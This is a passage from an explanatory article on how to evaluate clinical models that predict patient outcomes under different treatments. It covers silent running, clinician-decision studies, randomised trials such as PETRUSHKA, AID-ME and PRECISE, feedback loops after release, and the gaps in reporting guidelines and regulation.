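The radiotherapy example is in the top row. Patients with a good prognosis get the same treatment as before, so a wider gap between the groups must mean the others are doing worse. These rules assume the model divides patients into just two groups and that everyone or nobody received treatment beforehand, which is rarely true. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore offer them as a way to investigate models already in use, not as a test for new ones. In their simulations, the c-statistic of harmful models rose by more than 0.1 without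 any extreme treatment effects.

A correct counterfactual outcome predictor would avoid this mistake. It would predict 70% survival with or without radiotherapy for slow-growing tumours, and 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without for fast-growing ones. The hospital would then give radiotherapy only to patients with fast-growing tumours, and 550 patients would survive, with half as many courses of radiotherapy.

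An incorrect model of treatment response could be harder to catch than an ordinary risk model. Suppose confounding leads it to predict that 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, with or without radiotherapy. Doctors stop giving these patients radiotherapy and 20% survive, so the prediction without treatment is correct. The prediction with radiotherapy is wrong, but nobody checks it because these patients no longer receive radiotherapy. Later observational studies would also lack overlap, because they would have no treated patients to compare with untreated ones.

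*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar danger with ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. A hospital might refuse ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, such as some stem-cell transplant recipients. If ECMO later improved enough to save such patients, the hospital's records would not show it.

Doctors sometimes withhold treatment because a patient is predicted to die, when the patient would have died even with treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts this as a self-fulfilling prophecy because the prediction changed how the patient died, though not whether. The patient lost nothing, but the record looks the same as that of a patient whom treatment would have saved, so doctors cannot learn from either death whether treatment would have helped.

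### Silent running

In silent running, a model makes predictions for current patients, but doctors don't see the predictions. This tests whether the model works with live data, which may arrive late, incomplete or in a different format from the training data. Developers can also see how often the model's advice would have differed from doctors' decisions, and compare its predictions with outcomes it has not yet influenced.

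The PRECISE sepsis trial shows how useful even a small check can be. Morrison, Overley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Development to implementation to evaluation* how they built the trial into the electronic records of six Emory Healthcare hospitals in Atlanta. An algorithm sorts patients into four groups by temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure. Earlier analyses suggested that patients in one group, who have low blood pressure but otherwise normal vital signs, are less likely to die if they receive balanced fluids instead of normal saline.

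The team ran the algorithm silently on 25 patients and recalculated each result outside the hospital's system. In the four cases with missing vital signs, the system had filled the gaps with zeros and classified the patients anyway. A missing blood pressure could have looked like the low pressure that marks the target group. After the team changed the rules to exclude incomplete records, the algorithm correctly classified all of the next 25 patients.

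Checking the system on 25 patients is enough to find a common fault, but it would have a 7% chance of missing an error that affected one patient in ten. The system also accepts any number, even an impossible one, so a mistyped blood pressure would enter the calculation.

Silent running cannot show how doctors will respond. Its comparison with recorded outcomes also has the weaknesses described in the section on measuring accuracy.

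### Studies of doctors' decisions

The next step is to show doctors the predictions and record what they do. In the most informative version, each doctor chooses a treatment before seeing the prediction and again afterwards. Such a study can show whether doctors understand the output, ignore it or follow it too readily.

*Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* describes a study in which teams treating several types of cancer used AI during their meetings. The AI refined 10.3% of their final recommendations and replaced 3.4%. In PRECISE, doctors see an alert when they order saline for a patient in the target group who has been assigned to the intervention. They dismissed 26.3% of the 1,378 alerts.

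Doctors' use of a model may also fade after the first visit. In *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues (2025) tested a system for treating depression that includes a neural network. The network estimates a patient's chance of remission on each of ten drugs or drug combinations. At the first treatment visit, 67% of doctors looked at these estimates, but only 7% did at the second and almost none did after that. The developers had intended the estimates for the first two visits, so the decline is not necessarily a failure, but it limits how much the network could have contributed to the results.

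These figures describe how doctors behaved and can help in planning a trial, but they don't show whether the doctors were right. Suppose a model changes 3.4% of treatments, and each change lowers the patient's risk of death from 20% to 10%. Mortality across all patients would fall by only 0.34 percentage points, and a trial would need more than 200,000 patients in each arm to detect this reliably. A trial that randomised only patients for whom the doctor and the model disagreed would need about 200 in each arm. Researchers could find these patients by screening about 12,000, provided that doctors recorded their own choice first.

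### Randomised trials of care with and without a model

The most direct way to test whether a model helps patients is to randomise access to it and compare outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising doctors or other caregivers instead of individual patients. If patients were randomised, a doctor who saw the model's advice for one patient might apply what they learned to the next, who is supposed to receive ordinary care.

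Such trials are still uncommon. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a review from October 2026, found 11 studies, and only five of them reported patient outcomes. Two trials of antidepressant choice are especially relevant because they tested systems that predict how a patient would do on each of several drugs.

The larger one tested PETRUSHKA, a web-based tool that ranks antidepressants for each patient. Its developers used data from 130 randomised trials with more than 40,000 participants and the records of over 25 million primary care patients in England, according to *Extending the Impact of Mood Disorder Care Through Treatment Optimization and Accessibility*. The tool also takes into account which side effects patients say they most want to avoid.

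Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues randomised 540 people in Brazil, Canada and the UK to the PETRUSHKA tool or to usual care, and published the results in March 2026 in *A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder*. Within eight weeks, 17% of the PETRUSHKA group had stopped taking the prescribed drug, compared with 27% of the usual-care group (relative risk 0.62, 0.44 to 0.88). At 24 weeks, the PETRUSHKA group also scored about two points lower on a 27-point scale of depressive symptoms.

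The result for stopping treatment is encouraging. The result for symptoms is weaker, because only about half of the participants provided a score at 24 weeks and there was no significant difference at eight weeks. Participants also knew whether they had used the tool, and people who help choose a drug may be more willing to keep taking it.

The trial does not show that the individual predictions were responsible. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports that the most common choices with the tool were mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine, while doctors in the usual-care group mostly prescribed sertraline, citalopram and fluoxetine. Patients might have done just as well if every doctor had received the same short list of well-tolerated drugs. A third arm in which doctors used such a list, or only asked patients about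 side effects, would have helped separate these explanations.

The same article reports no significant benefit among patients treated by psychiatrists. In an editorial on the trial, Gregory Simon of Kaiser Permanente suggested that the tool may help psychiatrists less because of their experience. That is plausible, but subtracting the primary care patients from the totals leaves only 33 people, too few to test it well. Of these, 5 of the 15 in the tool group stopped treatment, compared with 3 of the 18 in the group without it.

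AID-ME had a more dramatic result, but the evidence is much weaker. Benrimoh and colleagues randomised 47 clinicians, of whom 27 recruited patients. At the end, 12 of 42 patients (28.6%) whose clinicians had the system were in remission, compared with none of the 19 in the control group (p = 0.01). The trial stopped early for lack of money. The team would have expected about 10% of the control group, or about two patients, to recover. If two had, the same test would have given a p-value of about 0.19. The test also treats patients as independent, although the trial randomised clinicians.

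Clinicians with the system also received advice from rules based on treatment guidelines, and they used those rules far more than the neural network's estimates. The network ranked escitalopram first for most patients, which leaves little room for individual tailoring. Many of the researchers worked for the system's developer or owned shares in it. The team calls the evidence preliminary and recommends that independent researchers repeat the trial.

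A trial can also show no benefit from a system that clinicians find helpful. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a language model that checks clinicians' work in Kenya. The evaluation problem is the same as for a model that predicts outcomes under different treatments, which this tool does not do. One clinician credits the tool with prompting her to listen to a baby's heart, which led to the diagnosis of a heart defect (NPR, *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026). Yet across nearly 10,000 visits at 16 clinics, the tool did not significantly reduce treatment failure within 14 days (Pkhakadze, *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Shows No Benefit Over Standard Care*, 2026).

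Comparing patients before and after a model's introduction is cheaper but less reliable. In a Danish study described in the colorectal cancer review, doctors used predicted one-year mortality to decide how intensively to prepare patients for surgery. Of the 194 patients treated this way, 19.1% had severe complications, compared with 28.0% under standard care. Some of the difference may have come from other improvements at the hospital. Better preparation might also have helped every patient, whatever the model predicted.

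Even a randomised trial may not test whether the model selects the right patients. By September 2026, PRECISE had randomised 2,012 patients, all from the group that the algorithm predicts will benefit. The trial can therefore show whether steering these patients towards balanced fluids saves lives, but not whether they gain more than other patients would, so a positive result would not prove that hospitals need the algorithm. Randomising patients from all four groups would answer both questions.

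### Monitoring after release

Once a model is in use, the hospital should monitor changes in the data, the patients and the available treatments. PRECISE had to pause from October 2024 to March 2025 because of a national shortage of intravenous fluids. Hospitals need a similar procedure for stopping a model that recommends a scarce treatment.

Falling accuracy is difficult to interpret because it can be a sign of success. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, so that staff can intervene. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 40% receive home visits, which reduce their risk to 20%. The model now seems to overestimate their risk. If the developer retrains it on the new data, the prediction drops to 20%, staff stop the visits, and the risk goes back up to 40%.

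Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that this possibility affects how we should read studies that find a model performs poorly after release, such as Wong and colleagues' 2021 evaluation of a widely used sepsis model. The model may have been bad at predicting sepsis, but its warnings could also have led doctors to prevent some of the outcomes it predicted.

*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) presents an algorithm, OP-AB, that checks whether a model's predictions are changing outcomes. It tests a set number of cases and gives a yes-or-no answer. A hospital could repeat the check at intervals, since a model's influence can grow or fade. A "yes" would not show whether patients were doing better or worse.

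*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight, when retraining, to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. Giving those outcomes less weight would slow the feedback from predictions to training data, but it cannot provide outcomes for treatments that nobody receives. Patients treated despite a poor prediction can provide some, but doctors probably chose them because they looked stronger than their records suggested, which brings back confounding.

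A better solution is to keep some randomisation after release. The hospital could hide the predictions for a small random share of patients, or randomise treatment when the predicted outcomes are nearly equal. With 20,000 patients a year and a mortality of 20%, hiding the predictions for 5% of patients would measure the model's effect on mortality to within about 2.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large increase in mortality, but not a modest benefit. If earlier trials had already shown a clear benefit, hiding the predictions would be hard to justify.

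The hospital should also record each recommendation, the treatment given and the doctor's reason for any disagreement. Without these data, nobody can tell whether a change in outcomes came from the model, from doctors overruling it or from something else.

### Reporting guidelines and regulators

Several guidelines apply to these models, but they usually focus mainly on how well a model predicts recorded outcomes. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for reporting prediction models, and PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging their quality and risk of bias. In 2025, van Geloven and colleagues proposed adding the estimand to both, so that developers must state the treatment conditions under which each prediction holds. In a response to TRIPOD+AI, van Amsterdam and others also asked developers to report which treatments a model targets and how they expect treatment decisions to change.

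TARGET, the checklist for trial emulations by Cashin, Hansford and colleagues described earlier, comes closer to what a counterfactual outcome predictor needs. But following every item on a reporting checklist doesn't make a study's assumptions true, because the records may still omit the reasons for treatment.

In 2022, Xu and colleagues also published a plan to develop a guideline specifically for reporting causal and counterfactual prediction models in biomedicine.

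Regulators have paid more attention to what happens after release. The US Food and Drug Administration's principles on machine learning (2021) and on planned updates to models (2023) both mention monitoring for safety, but according to van Amsterdam and colleagues, this seems to mean mostly monitoring predictive performance. They make the same criticism of a 2023 European Medicines Agency paper on AI in the development and use of medicines. A hospital that monitored only predictive performance could miss the extra deaths in the radiotherapy example, or notice a drop in calibration and make the model worse in response.

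Proposals for evaluating generative models of patient records have a similar gap. Stanford HAI recommends five checks: performance on rare and common events, calibration, the share of simulated futures the model fails to complete, reliance on administrative shortcuts such as discharge codes, and performance in different patient populations. A model could pass all five and still make the errors TWICE made with potassium chloride.

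None of these checklists, principles or proposals requires evidence that a model correctly predicts what would have happened if a patient had received a different treatment. A developer could therefore meet them all without showing that the model is fit to choose treatments.

### When no trial is feasible

Hospitals should be reluctant to accept that a trial is impossible, or too slow to finish before the treatments are out of date, although this may be true for some decisions. Researchers can often randomise access to a model even when they cannot randomise the treatment. For example, transplant centres could be randomly chosen to see predictions of survival with and without a new liver, while surgeons continued to make the decisions. PRECISE also shows that hospitals can run a large trial inside their existing record system, although its ethics board waived individual consent partly because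 the risk was minimal.

If a trial is impossible, supporters of a model can argue that ordinary care is often untested too. Doctors still have to choose a treatment, and a model with published assumptions may do better than one surgeon's impression. Refusing to use the model also has consequences for patients.

The strongest reply is that doctors make different mistakes. One surgeon refuses a patient whom another would accept, so some similar patients receive each treatment, and comparing them can eventually reveal the mistake. A model can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, which removes the evidence needed to discover it. This objection is weaker if the model only advises, doctors often disagree with it, and the hospital preserves some variation in treatment.

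The evidence required should depend on how much harm a wrong choice could do and whether doctors could reverse it in time. The table applies only to models that have already passed the checks on past records and a period of silent running.

| Decision | Further evidence needed before routine use | For use if no trial is feasible | Against use if no trial is feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest stakes, easy to reverse: choosing between established diabetes drugs | A study of doctors' decisions, then monitoring of outcomes | Doctors already accept every option, and a patient can switch after a few months | Small errors add up over many patients, and a simple rule may work as well |
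| Serious but usually reversible: choosing an antidepressant | A randomised trial with outcomes that matter to patients | The tool can be limited to approved drugs and can include the patient's preferences | Researchers have already run such trials, so it is hard to claim that they are impossible |
| High stakes, with little time to correct a mistake: fluids and vasopressors in sepsis | A randomised trial large enough to detect harm, with rules for stopping | The model can be limited to treatments that doctors often choose in the same situation | Hidden confounding is likely, and a patient may die before anyone notices the error |
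| Irreversible: refusing a transplant, ECMO or cancer treatment | A trial that randomises centres, plus agreement with any trials of the treatment itself | When organs or machines are scarce, someone must go without, and existing rules may be no better tested | If the model is wrong about the patients it excludes, nobody may ever find out |
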